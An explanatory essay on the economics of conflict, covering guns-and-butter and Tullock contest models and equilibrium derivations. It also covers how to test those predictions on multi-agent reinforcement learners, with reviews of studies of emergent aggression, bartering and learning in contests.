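# When learning agents fight instead of produce: testing the economics of conflict under scarcity

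## Production, appropriation and learning agents

The economics of conflict studies how self-interested parties divide their effort between producing goods and fighting over them. In the simplest case, two neighbouring agents each have a fixed amount of time to spend growing food, raiding the other's store or guarding their own. Time spent raiding or guarding produces no food, so fighting leaves the pair poorer. But an agent that only farms may lose its harvest to a neighbour that raids. Economists have formulas that predict how the two will split their time.

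Economists wrote those formulas for people, firms and states. In the past decade or so, computer scientists have put learning programs in much the same position. These programs begin with no knowledge of farming or raiding and learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Can the economists' formulas predict what they learn to do? Testing this would either give anyone who lets AI agents share a limited resource some idea of when to expect conflict, or show where the formulas fail.

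### Production and appropriation in economics

Production is effort that creates goods. Appropriation is effort that goes to taking other people's goods or defending one's own. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) places the tradeoff between the two at the centre of the field. Defence counts as appropriation because it creates no goods and is needed only when others might take them. A farmer, for example, builds a fence against raiders only because raiders exist. Economists use the term "arming" for the resources a party puts into either kind of appropriation.

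Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict by how the parties' efforts combine. On a farm, one worker's labour adds to another's, but in a conflict the parties choose costly inputs that work against each other, so more effort by one side lowers the other's chance of winning. The definition covers lawsuits and lobbying as well as war, and it does not require fighting. Two neighbours who arm heavily but never fight still pay for their arms, though they may benefit, since arms deter attack and improve a party's bargaining position. Economists call a division of goods agreed under the threat of conflict a settlement.

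The idea that people can take goods as well as produce or trade them is older than the economics of conflict. Francis Edgeworth, one of the founders of mathematical economics, wrote in 1881 that people pursue their self-interest either without the consent of those affected, which he called war in a wide sense, or with their consent, which he called contract. In 1906 Vilfredo Pareto divided human effort into producing goods and appropriating goods that others had produced. Skaperdas and Vaidya quote both men and point out that economists spent the next century studying production and contract rather than appropriation and war.

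The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo seems to have been the first to model formally the choice between producing and taking, in a 1954 book on economic development. According to *Main research areas*, the University of Oslo's overview of his work, Haavelmo wanted to explain why some regions were so much richer than others. He rejected explanations such as natural resources or greater skill, and looked for a model in which large disparities arise even though people behave in roughly the same way everywhere. He thought such a model needed to include appropriation, among other things. His work on statistical method changed how economists test their theories, but his work on appropriation had, in the words of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, "no discernible impact".

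The economics of conflict revived around 1990, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit this largely to Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. Hirshleifer used the term "technologies of conflict" for the formulas that turn each side's arming into a chance of winning. Most economists now call them contest success functions. This work led to the guns-and-butter model, in which each party divides one resource between arms and production. The field has grown, but Skaperdas and Vaidya still complain that it has had almost no influence on how other economists think.

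These models assume, as ordinary economics does, that each party is self-interested and cares only about the goods it ends up with. They drop the seldom stated assumption that somebody enforces property rights perfectly and at no cost. In the most extreme versions there are no courts or police, and a party owns what it can hold. The models also assume that each party knows what arming costs, how arming affects the outcome and what the other side stands to gain, and that it calculates its best course from this.

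### How a reinforcement learner works

A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Its designer decides what earns reward, for example one point for each unit of food collected. At every step the program receives an observation, such as a picture of the ground around it, and chooses an action, such as moving, harvesting or striking. The simulated world then changes and returns a reward, which is zero on most steps. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. The policy is more or less random at the start, and training changes it to increase the reward.

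Economists will recognise most of these terms but may misread them. Rawat (2026) sets out the differences in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. An economist's agent is a person, a firm or a social planner, while here the agent is the algorithm. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, not a government measure. Learning, which in economics often means revising one's beliefs, is here mostly a method of computation. The difference between utility and reward matters most for testing a theory. An economist has to infer what people want from what they choose, whereas the designer of a learner specifies its reward. A laboratory volunteer who declines to rob a partner may be acting out of kindness or embarrassment. If a learner is rewarded only for its own food, the experimenter has built in the self-interest that the conflict models assume.

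Learners weigh future reward as well as present reward, usually at a discount. The quantity a learner tries to increase is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With γ at 0.99, a unit of food 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a unit now. With γ at 0.9 it counts for practically nothing.

There are many ways to train a policy. One of the simplest, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step the program corrects that estimate a little:

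Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. It equals the reward r just received, plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves to correct this error. Over millions of steps, value spreads backwards from the arrival of food to the actions that led to it.

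A program that always took the action with the highest estimate would never learn about actions it had not tried. So the designer makes it explore, typically by acting at random some fraction of the time. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) began with entirely random actions and lowered the random fraction to one in ten during training.

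Learning is harder when several agents share a world, because each agent's behavior changes as it learns. In the most common setup, each learner treats the others as part of its surroundings and does not reason about what they are learning. Its estimates can then become outdated. A field that was safe to farm during the first million steps may be dangerous in the second million. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation (2017)* describes agents that harvest apples from a shared stock that they can exhaust. A lone learner steadily improved its returns and found a sustainable way to harvest. With several learners, more learning did not reliably bring more food. Once apples ran short, the agents began to knock each other out of the game, and this became more widespread as training continued.

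### Why aggression can emerge

Those agents attacked without being told to. Leibo and colleagues likewise rewarded agents only for collecting apples, not for hitting rivals, and aggressive policies still emerged where apples were scarce.

An agent can learn to strike rivals without any hostility if striking brings it more food. Suppose that a strike removes a rival for 25 steps. The striker gives up one unit of food it could have collected on that step, then collects an extra tenth of a unit on each of the next 25 steps because the rival is absent. With γ at 0.99, the extra food is worth about 2.2 units, more than twice the unit given up. During exploration the learner will sometimes strike by accident, more food than usual will follow, and the update rule will raise the estimated value of striking. After enough repetitions the learner strikes on purpose, in the limited sense that its policy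 now picks the action. With γ at 0.9, the extra food is worth only about 0.84 units, so an accurate estimate will favor collecting food over striking.

This is close to the calculation in the economists' models, where a party arms as long as the goods it can win or protect are worth more than those it could have produced instead. The resemblance is the main reason to expect the models to apply to learning agents, but it has limits. Removing a rival for 25 steps is exclusion, and the striker gains only what the rival would have gathered in that time, whereas a raider in the opening example takes food that the other has already grown. Learning agents can also miss an attack that would gain them food, if they seldom try it while exploring or if the food comes so long afterwards that they never learn to associate it with the attack.

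### Equilibrium and learned policy

What a conflict model yields is an equilibrium: a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, if uᵢ is agent i's payoff, xᵢ* its equilibrium choice and x₋ᵢ* the equilibrium choices of everyone else, then

uᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*)

for every alternative xᵢ. A theorist works this out on paper from the payoffs. A learned policy is whatever rule a program happens to be following when training stops, and nothing in the definition of an equilibrium guarantees that the two will agree.

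A simple contest shows how individual incentives can leave both agents worse off. Two agents compete for a prize worth 1. Each gets a share in proportion to its effort and gives up c for each unit of effort, which we can think of as food left ungrown. If the rival's effort is s, an agent's best reply is √(s/c) − s. When c is 1 for both, each agent's equilibrium effort is 1/4, so each gets half the prize and has a net payoff of 1/4. Both would do better if they made no effort and split the prize, but this is not an equilibrium, because either one could then take the whole prize with the slightest effort.

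Suppose the agents take turns, each moving straight to its best reply. When effort costs both the same, if one starts at 0.04, the other replies with 0.16, the first moves to 0.24, and within another turn they are almost at the equilibrium. When effort costs one agent ten times as much, they cycle instead. If the low-cost agent starts at a token effort of 0.01, the high-cost agent replies with about 0.022, and the low-cost agent raises its effort to about 0.125. The high-cost agent's best reply is then to give up, so the low-cost agent drops back to its token effort and the cycle repeats. The two never reach the equilibrium, which is at about 0.083 for the low-cost agent and 0.008 for the high-cost agent.

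Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, studied this family of contests, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Earlier researchers had found that agents who jump straight to their best reply converge when their costs are alike but often fail to when costs differ. Elkind and colleagues proved that agents who move gradually towards their best reply reach the equilibrium whatever the mix of costs, as long as each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. This is encouraging because most learning algorithms also move in small steps. However, the proof covers agents who can calculate their best reply, while a reinforcement learner has to find it by trial and error.

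Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, stress that learning agents may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Depending on the game and the algorithm, their behaviour may converge, cycle or become chaotic. In a Tullock contest, some learners reach the equilibrium, provided they start close enough to it. Training can also leave reinforcement learners with a poor policy without any warning sign, as Rawat notes, and small details of the code can determine whether they settle on a policy at all.

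A mismatch between a formula and a group of learners has at least two possible explanations. The formula may describe the situation badly, or the learners may have stopped somewhere that is not an equilibrium. An experimenter can partly distinguish these by freezing every policy except one and training that one further. If its reward rises, the group was not at an equilibrium. If its reward stays flat, the group may have been at an equilibrium, or the extra training may have failed to find an improvement. For the same reason, it is much harder to confirm a model's exact number, such as the fraction of its time an agent spends on arming, than to confirm that fighting rises or falls when conditions change.

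### Scarcity, attack cost and capability

In a simulated world, an experimenter can directly set the conditions that matter most in the economists' models. Scarcity is how little there is to gather or win compared with what the agents could use. Attack cost is what an agent gives up to attack, whether time, stored goods or its own safety. Capability is what an agent brings to the contest. It can mean a larger endowment, higher productivity, greater fighting strength or a better capacity to learn, and these may not all push behaviour in the same direction.

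## The guns-and-butter model

In the guns-and-butter model, how much two agents arm depends on how strongly arming affects who gets the goods. The contest success function describes this effect, and its output can be read as either an agent's chance of winning or its share of the goods.

### What arming buys

Write G₁ and G₂ for the two agents' arming and p₁ for the first agent's chance of winning. Theorists most often use the ratio form:

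p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

The second agent's chance of winning is 1 − p₁, and if neither agent arms, each has a chance of one half. Only the ratio of their arming matters, so 20 units against 10 give the same odds as 200 against 100. Tullock used this formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend resources competing for a privilege such as a monopoly. When m is 1, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total arming.

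The number m measures how effective arming is. If one agent arms with 60 units and the other with 40, the better-armed agent wins 55% of the time when m is 0.5, 60% when m is 1, 77% when m is 3 and 98% when m is 10. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, treat m as a measure of how little luck matters. The ratio form results exactly if each side's performance is its arming multiplied by a random number from a particular distribution, and the better performance wins. As m approaches zero, the better-armed side's chance of winning approaches one half, and as m grows without limit, it approaches certainty.

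Effectiveness also determines how much each additional unit of arming raises the chance of winning. When m is 1 or less, each unit adds less than the one before. When m is above 1, each unit at first adds more than the one before. For example, if m is 3 and the rival has 100 units, these gains grow until the agent has about 79 units and a one-in-three chance of winning, then shrink.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative, the difference or logistic form:

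p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(G₂ − G₁)))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and k plays roughly the same role as m in the ratio form. The chance of winning now depends on the difference between the two sides' arming. With k at 0.04, an agent with a lead of 5 units wins 55% of the time, whether the arming is 10 against 5 or 105 against 100. Under the ratio form with m at 1, the same two leads give chances of 67% and 51%.

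The two formulas differ most for an agent with no arms. Under the ratio form, it loses everything to a rival with any arms. Under the difference form with k at 0.04, an unarmed agent facing 50 units still has a 12% chance of winning, or keeps 12% of the goods. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like an open battlefield, where both sides are well informed and weapons stay effective. He preferred the difference form where the loser can hide, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted, because a defeated side seldom loses everything. He also argued from military experience that extra troops help most when the armies are about equal, which is true under the difference form but not the ratio form.

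Data have not settled the choice between the two forms. Hwang built a formula that has both as limiting cases and fitted contest functions to battles from the seventeenth century and the Second World War. Hwang also reported that the field had no consensus on which form is more plausible. One difficulty is that researchers can rarely observe effort. According to Jia and colleagues, they instead use proxies such as casualties or troop numbers, which leave out morale and intelligence. Effort also changes with how the contest is going. When Jia estimated contest functions from professional basketball, he excluded games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players, and games from the last weeks of the season, when some teams had nothing left to play for.

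This is easier in a simulated world, because the program can log every strike and its result, and the designer's rules determine how arming turns into goods. An experimenter can therefore write one of these formulas into the world or estimate which is closer to the rules already there.

### Dividing the resource

The version of the model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out starts with two identical agents, each with an amount R of some resource, which we can think of as time or labour. Agent 1 puts G₁ into arming and the remaining R − G₁ into production, where each unit yields one unit of goods. Agent 2 does the same. Together they produce

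B = 2R − G₁ − G₂

All of this output is up for grabs. Agent 1's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the total:

V₁ = p₁(2R − G₁ − G₂)

The payoff formula can describe either a fight in which the winner takes everything or a division of the output in proportion to each agent's chance of winning. Under the division, an agent with p₁ = 0.6 keeps 60% of what it grew and takes 60% of what the other grew. The formula covers both cases because the agents are risk neutral, meaning that they value a 60% chance of 100 units as much as 60 units for certain.

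If agent 1 moves one unit from production to arming, total output falls by one unit, but agent 1 would have received only the fraction p₁ of that unit. At even odds, half of the lost output would have gone to its rival. Each agent ignores its rival's share of the loss, so each arms more than would be good for the pair.

### Solving for the equilibrium

Agent 1 picks the G₁ that makes V₁ as large as possible, taking G₂ as given. At the best choice, the gain from one more unit of arming just equals its cost:

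(∂p₁/∂G₁) × B = p₁

On the left is the rise in the chance of winning, multiplied by the output at stake. On the right is the agent's expected share of the one unit of goods that nobody produces. For the ratio form, the rise in the chance of winning is

∂p₁/∂G₁ = mG₁ᵐ⁻¹G₂ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)²

Since the agents are identical, look for an equilibrium in which both choose the same amount G. The expression above then shrinks to m/(4G). The chance of winning is 1/2 and total output is 2(R − G), so the condition becomes

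(m/(4G)) × 2(R − G) = 1/2

Multiplying both sides by 2G gives m(R − G) = G, and therefore

G* = mR/(m + 1)

Each agent gets half of the output that remains, which is R − G*, or

V* = R/(m + 1)

If each unit of production yielded β units of goods instead of one, β would multiply both sides of the condition and cancel. The agents would arm just as much and have β times as many goods to divide.

With R at 100, the formulas give these results for each agent:

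| Effectiveness (m) | Arming | Goods received |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 |
| Neither agent arms | 0 | 100 |

When m is 1 and the rival arms with 50, the agent gets more by also arming with 50 than by arming with 40 or 60. If both arm with 50, they produce 100 between them and the agent gets 50. If the agent cuts its arming to 40, total output rises to 110, but its share falls to 44% and it gets 48.9. If it raises its arming to 60, its share rises to 55%, but output falls to 90 and it gets 49.1.

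A higher m makes both agents poorer. Each has more to gain from a small lead in arming, so both arm more and end up equally armed, with less to divide.

Simulated worlds usually hold more than two agents. The ratio form extends to them easily: an agent's chance is its own Gᵐ divided by the sum of everyone's. Repeating the derivation for n identical agents who all contest one common output gives

G* = m(n − 1)R / (1 + m(n − 1))

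With ten agents and m at 1, each agent puts 90 of its 100 units into arming and receives 10. Each arms this heavily because, as before, the others bear most of the loss in production. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of winning loses only a tenth of a unit for each unit it stops producing. This is the extreme case, since it requires every agent to be within reach of every other agent's harvest.

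### Why the agents do not disarm

Both agents would be better off if neither armed, with 100 units each. Under the ratio form, this is never an equilibrium because, as in the simple contest over a prize, an agent that arms with a single unit against an unarmed rival takes all the output. Here that is 199 units, whatever the value of m.

Once arming begins, it grows. When m is 1 and R is 100, an agent's best reply to a rival with G units of arms is √(200G) − G. If one agent starts with 1 unit and the two then take turns making their best replies, those replies are about 13, 38, 49 and 50 units.

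Submission by one agent would not be stable either. If the second agent stops arming, the first does better by cutting its own arming to almost nothing, which gives the second a reason to arm again. Hirshleifer considered it a crucial flaw that the ratio form rules out both peace and submission, since both sometimes happen.

The difference form allows them. An agent that arms slightly against an unarmed rival no longer jumps from half the goods to all of them. With k at 0.005, the first unit of arming raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.1%, while total output falls from 200 to 199. Its payoff drops from 100 to 99.75, and it does better to stay unarmed. Putting the difference form into the equilibrium condition, where the rise in the chance of winning is k/4 for equally armed agents, gives

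G* = R − 1/k

when that number is positive, and zero arming otherwise. With R at 100, the agents stay at peace as long as k is no more than 0.01. With k at 0.02 they arm with 50 each, the same as under the ratio form with m at 1.

To illustrate submission, Hirshleifer used a prize of fixed size that one side valued at 400 and the other at 100, with k set to 0.04. The side that valued it more put in about 66 units of effort. The other put in nothing, because a 6.7% chance of winning without effort was worth more to it than competing.

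In several standard models, including the simplest contest over a fixed prize, the difference form often has no equilibrium in which each side chooses a single level of arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say theorists use it less for this reason. This makes the ratio form more convenient, but it isn't evidence that real conflicts follow that form.

### What happens when the resource shrinks

Suppose R falls from 100 to 50 for both agents. Under the ratio form with m = 1, each agent's arming falls from 50 to 25, and so do the goods it ends up with. Arming still takes half of each agent's resources. In general, it takes the fraction m/(m + 1), whatever R is.

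When R falls, the model predicts that each agent will spend fewer units on arming but the same fraction of its resource. Scarcity of this kind therefore doesn't make agents more aggressive by either measure, though many people would expect it to. A model with a contested pool, where the goods at stake are fixed in advance, can give a different answer.

Even this result depends on the contest success function. With k at 0.02, the difference form gives the same 50 units of arming at an R of 100, so that observation alone could not distinguish the two formulas. At an R of 50, the difference form gives zero arming, because there is too little output for a small lead to be worth having. An experiment that varied R would therefore reveal more about which formula applies than one that measured arming very precisely at a single R.

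### The cost of conflict in real economies

In the worked example with m at 1, conflict uses up half of what the agents have. Skaperdas and Vaidya compare the costs of actual conflict with the inefficiencies that economists usually study. Estimated losses from taxes that distort people's choices range from 0.5% to about 2.5% of GDP, and those from trade restrictions range from 0.01% to 0.2%. World military spending in 2023 was over two trillion dollars, about 2.3% of world GDP. One study they cite estimated the total cost of conflict at 8% of long-run consumption for the average country over three decades, and at around half in many poor countries. Another, covering 115 conflicts, found that war-torn economies had lost 13% of GDP ten years after the war began, and about 20% when it was a civil war.

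Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude that the costs of conflict far exceed those of taxes and tariffs. Military spending alone falls within the range of estimates for taxes, so their conclusion depends on adding the damage done by wars, along with crime and the cost of preventing it. They accept that military research has produced useful civilian technology, but argue that the same money spent directly on civilian research should achieve at least as much.

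The figure of about half for many poor countries is close to the model's result when m is 1, but this does not confirm the model, because nobody has measured m for those countries and the study's figure includes destruction, which the model leaves out. For richer countries, the model predicts losses that are much too large if it is applied to the whole economy. Skaperdas and Vaidya attribute such differences to law, government and social norms, which keep much of a country's output from being fought over.

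National accounts can hide the loss. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that spending on security counts towards GDP, so a violent society could have a higher GDP than a peaceful one that is better off. In the worked example, if arms are valued at the resources used to make them, output is 200 units whether the agents arm with 50 each or not at all, even though arming leaves fewer goods to consume.

They argue that economists should do more than add conflict to the list of inefficiencies, because it can overturn standard results. Their example is a small country in which two groups contest some of the land that produces oil. In the textbook account, the country gains by opening to trade. But if the world price of oil is somewhat higher than the domestic price, trade makes the contested land more valuable and both groups arm more. Over a range of prices, the extra arming costs more than the country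 gains from trade. They cite a study of Colombia, where oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005 and paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 14% in the average oil-producing municipality. This supports the link between the value of a prize and the effort to seize it, but it does not test the formula for how much each side arms.

### Limits of the model

The agents arm, produce and divide the goods only once, so they cannot retaliate, build a reputation or weaken a rival to have an easier time later. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that when fighting changes the two sides' strength well into the future, a party that cares enough about the future may fight even though settling would be better for it in the short run. The one-period model also has no discount factor γ, which can determine whether a strike is worth the food the learner gives up.

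Another limit is that the model assumes full information. A reinforcement learner has to try enough different amounts of arming, and see what each one yields, before it can behave as if it knew the contest success function.

Arming is a continuous quantity in the model, so an agent can choose 33.3 units as easily as 50. In many simulated worlds, an agent either strikes or does not at each step. The fraction of steps spent striking or guarding over a long run may be a fair substitute for G, but coarse choices can change the result. For example, if an agent with 100 units must put all or none of them into arming, arming against an unarmed rival wins it only the 100 units that the rival produced. The agent would also have 100 if neither armed, so it gains nothing by arming, and peace can be an equilibrium even under the ratio form.

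The assumption of risk neutrality fits learning agents better than people. A standard reinforcement learner is trained to increase its average reward, so a fifty-fifty chance of 100 units is worth the same to it as 50 for certain. People often prefer the certain 50, which makes sharing the goods more attractive to them than a fight with the same average payoff.

The basic model also leaves out any advantage for the defender and any destruction from fighting. It predicts how much agents arm, not whether they fight. A count of attacks alone would therefore be a poor measure of G, because it would miss the time agents spend standing guard.

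## How the model is tested on learning agents

### From arming to an attack action

Because agents in most simulated worlds choose single actions rather than quantities of arming, an experimenter has to restate the guns-and-butter prediction in terms of one attack. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p and has a direct cost c, such as ammunition or damage to the attacker. It takes τ steps, and in each of those steps the agent could have produced w units of goods. Attacking then pays when

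p × loot > c + wτ

With p = 0.5, c = 2, w = 1 and τ = 5, an attacker uses up 2 units directly and forgoes 5 units of production, so at even odds the loot must exceed 14 units to justify the attack. If poorer soil lowers w to 0.5, the lost production falls to 2.5 units and the loot need only exceed 9. An agent next to a store of 12 units should therefore raid it only on the poorer soil.

Learners discount future reward, so if the loot arrives 20 steps after the attack and γ is 0.99, it counts for only 0.82 of its size, and the threshold rises from 14 to about 17. If a strike only excludes a rival for a while, the loot is the extra food the attacker gathers in that time. w should count only goods the agent expects to keep. In the basic guns-and-butter model, rivals can seize everything an agent grows, so an agent loses less by giving up production.

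P and the loot also depend on what the other agents do. If a rival guards its store and p drops to 0.25, the loot must exceed 28. If every agent raids, none builds up a store worth raiding. The inequality therefore gives one agent's best choice against the others' current behaviour, and the agents are in equilibrium only if each attacks when the inequality holds and not otherwise. An experimenter can read p and the loot from the logs if attacks are common, or, if they are rare, freeze the policies, force one agent to attack at chosen moments and record what happens.

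### Three grades of success

The direction of a change is the easiest thing for a model to predict correctly. In the example, lowering w should make attacks more common. But a population could pass this test for reasons unrelated to the model. If strikes carry no penalty and agents strike at random whenever they have no food in reach, they will also strike more on poor soil.

Matching the predicted threshold is a more demanding test. The experimenter varies the loot and checks whether attacks become more common than production near 14 units on the good soil and near 9 on the poor soil. The change will be gradual because learners explore. Under one common rule, the odds of attacking rather than producing equal e raised to the power of the expected net gain. On the good soil, such an agent attacks 27% of the time when the loot is 12, 50% when it is 14 and 73% when it is 16. The measured threshold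 is therefore the loot at which the agent attacks half the time.

The hardest prediction to match is the amount of arming. For example, when m is 3, the model predicts that two identical agents will each put 75 of their 100 units into arming. Theorists usually set m to 1, but that value suits this test poorly because the model then predicts 50 units, which is also the average for a program that has learned nothing and picks every amount from 0 to 100 equally often. With m at 3 or 0.5, the prediction is far enough from 50 to distinguish learning from chance.

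### What a sound test needs

Conditions in a simulated world tend to change together, so the experimenter has to vary them separately. Suppose the loot is a rival's store of 16 units. On good soil, an attacker gains 8 units on average from a raid and loses 7, so raiding is worthwhile. Poor soil might halve both the rival's store and the attacker's production. The attacker then gains 4 and loses 4.5, so raiding is no longer worthwhile. If the store stays at 16, the attacker gains 8 and loses 4.5, which is a larger net gain than on good soil. Less food can therefore lead to more or less fighting, depending on what else changes. If an experiment varies only the richness of the soil, the experimenter can't tell which prediction it has tested.

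A test also needs many training runs. Two populations that start from different random numbers can learn different policies, so even a million episodes from one trained population count as only one observation of the outcome of training. Correctly predicting the direction of one difference is weak evidence, because chance would produce the same result half the time. Getting five independent comparisons right by chance would happen about once in 32 tries.

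Finally, the experimenter should compute the prediction before training begins, taking m from the rules of the world or from forced fights at different levels of arming. If the experimenter instead estimates m from the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict, the model cannot fail the test, because for any level of arming there is a value of m that fits. For example, if each agent has 100 units and arms with 60, m = 1.5 fits exactly, and if each arms with 80, m = 4 does.

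### A precedent from trade

Researchers have already checked learned behaviour against a different part of economics. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, tested whether learning agents would behave as supply and demand predicts. In its simulated world, Fruit Market, half of the agents were good at growing apples but preferred bananas, and the other half were good at growing bananas but preferred apples. Agents earned 8 units of reward for eating their preferred fruit and 1 for eating the other. They started with no knowledge of trade and trained for about 800 million steps each.

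The agents learned to trade, and their prices moved as a textbook would suggest. When the two kinds of tree were equally common, the agents learned to swap apples and bananas one for one. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas. Johanson and colleagues then varied the frequency of each kind of tree from a fifth of normal to five times normal, and an apple generally traded for more bananas when apples were scarce and fewer when they were plentiful. The rules did not force prices to follow supply, since at every price on offer both sides did better by trading than by eating what they had grown.

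A second set of experiments was less successful. The researchers varied the reward that agents who liked apples got from them, and expected those agents to bid against each other when apples became more valuable. But raising the reward changed neither the price nor production, and lowering it reduced the price but not production. The researchers called the overall results "a partial success".

Part of the trouble seems to have been that moving took too little effort, so agents had hardly any reason to produce less when prices were low. When the researchers made moving take four times as much effort and added a trader with a fixed price, production rose smoothly with that price. Without the trader, agents who faced the higher effort barely learned to trade. So a test can fail because the theory is wrong, because the simulated world gives agents too little reason to respond, or because the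 agents never discover the behaviour in question.

The study tests the direction of change but not its size, because supply and demand theory gave no specific price for this world. Each point on its curves comes from a single trained population, so it is hard to know how much another run would have differed. The study also doesn't test appropriation. The agents failed to learn to trade by dropping or giving items, so the program swapped goods in one step once two offers were compatible, which made theft impossible. Anyone adapting Fruit Market to test a conflict model would have to remove that protection, and the agents might then no longer trade.

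### Whether learning reaches equilibrium

Most of the theory on learning in conflicts concerns the Tullock contest, where agents spend effort on a fixed prize, rather than the guns-and-butter model. When m is 1 and the agents are equally productive, the two are the same game. In the guns-and-butter model, agent 1's payoff is p₁(2R − G₁ − G₂). With m at 1, p₁ is G₁/(G₁ + G₂), so p₁(G₁ + G₂) is simply G₁ and the payoff becomes

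V₁ = 2R·p₁ − G₁

This is a Tullock contest for a prize of 2R in which each unit of arming costs 1, so results about learning in such contests apply exactly at m = 1 but not at other values of m.

The simplest kind of learning to analyse is best-response dynamics, in which agents take turns switching to their best reply. Ghosh (2023) proved in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that two identical agents converge to equilibrium very quickly this way. In the earlier guns-and-butter example, where one agent started with a single unit of arms, the fourth reply misses the equilibrium by only about 0.003 units. With three or more identical agents moving in random order, play still converges, but more slowly, with each further digit of accuracy taking about as many extra moves as the last.

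Ghosh gave an example in which unequal agents cycle although neither ever drops to zero effort. In the earlier example, where effort cost one agent ten times as much as the other, the cycle depended on the high-cost agent giving up entirely. That cycle could have been a quirk of the formula, because an agent facing a rival with zero effort has no best reply. Any effort, however small, wins the prize, and half that effort would win it just as surely.

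The proof by Elkind and colleagues that gradual adjustment reaches equilibrium extends to fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the average of its rivals' past actions. Averaging, like moving in small steps, stops an agent from overreacting to a rival's latest move. These proofs cover only contests with m up to 1. When m is above 1, each extra unit of arming can at first add more than the one before, so the argument no longer applies.

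All of these agents know the payoff formula. For agents that learn from reward instead, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, analyzed a smooth version of Q-learning. Each agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where T sets how much it explores. The agents play in networks of two-agent games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, after rescaling if necessary. The paper proves that if every agent explores, play converges to a single outcome from any starting point that gives each action a nonzero probability. Play can cycle forever if some agents don't explore.

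The agents converge to a quantal-response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still have some probability. The agent in the earlier example behaves this way, since it still attacked 27% of the time when the loot was only 12. The outcome is usually close to an ordinary equilibrium when T is small but can be far from it when T is large. An experimenter who leaves exploration on should therefore compare the learners with the quantal-response prediction.

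The theorem doesn't necessarily cover the guns-and-butter model, because arming reduces total output, so one agent's gain isn't simply the other's loss. It does cover the basic two-agent version if each agent's payoff is reduced by the amount its rival produces. The adjusted payoffs add up to zero, and since an agent can't control its rival's production, the subtraction doesn't change which of its own actions is better or by how much, so learning proceeds exactly as before. This adjustment doesn't work when three or more agents fight over one common output, because the contest doesn't break down into separate pairs, or when fighting destroys goods in a way that depends on both sides' arms. The theorem also applies to agents that face the same choice repeatedly, with no map to cross and no stores to build up.

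### Learners in a Tullock contest

A literature search found four studies that put learning algorithms into a Tullock contest, two of which use reinforcement learners. It found none that put them into a guns-and-butter game. The search may have missed studies of either kind.

Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, ran the most exact test. Each of four contestants has a private valuation of the prize between 1.0 and 1.5. In the first round they compete in two pairs, where both members pay what they bid and the higher bidder advances. The two winners then learn either each other's valuation or each other's first bid before competing in a final, a Tullock contest with m = 1. Theorists had already worked out the equilibrium, so the agents' bids could be checked against it. For instance, if both finalists value the prize at 1.25,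 each should bid 0.3125.

The researchers trained neural networks with two standard methods, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which make an action more likely when more reward than usual follows it. After 10,000 rounds of training, efforts in the final differed from the equilibrium by an average of about 0.001 with PPO and 0.006 with REINFORCE across ten separate runs, an error of 2% or less. A contestant would have gained practically nothing by switching to the equilibrium strategy.

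Pieroth and colleagues also paired a weak contestant with a strong one whose valuation could be as high as 2.0. Nobody had derived an equilibrium for this case, so they wrote a program that searches for a better strategy against the learned ones. Switching to the strategies it found would gain a contestant less than 0.01. Weak contestants with low valuations learned to bid nothing in the first round, while those with higher valuations bid more aggressively than strong contestants with the same valuation. The training runs reached roughly the same strategies each time, so the cycling that unequal agents show under best-response dynamics didn't appear.

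This is a success of the highest grade, since the learners got the amount right. When two finalists value the prize equally and know it, the final also has the same payoffs as the guns-and-butter model at m = 1. But the conditions were unusually favorable, because the contest lasts only two rounds and the researchers rewarded each finalist with its average winnings instead of drawing a winner. Their checking program took about two minutes on a game with two stages and about five hours on one with four, so it would be little help in a long simulated world.

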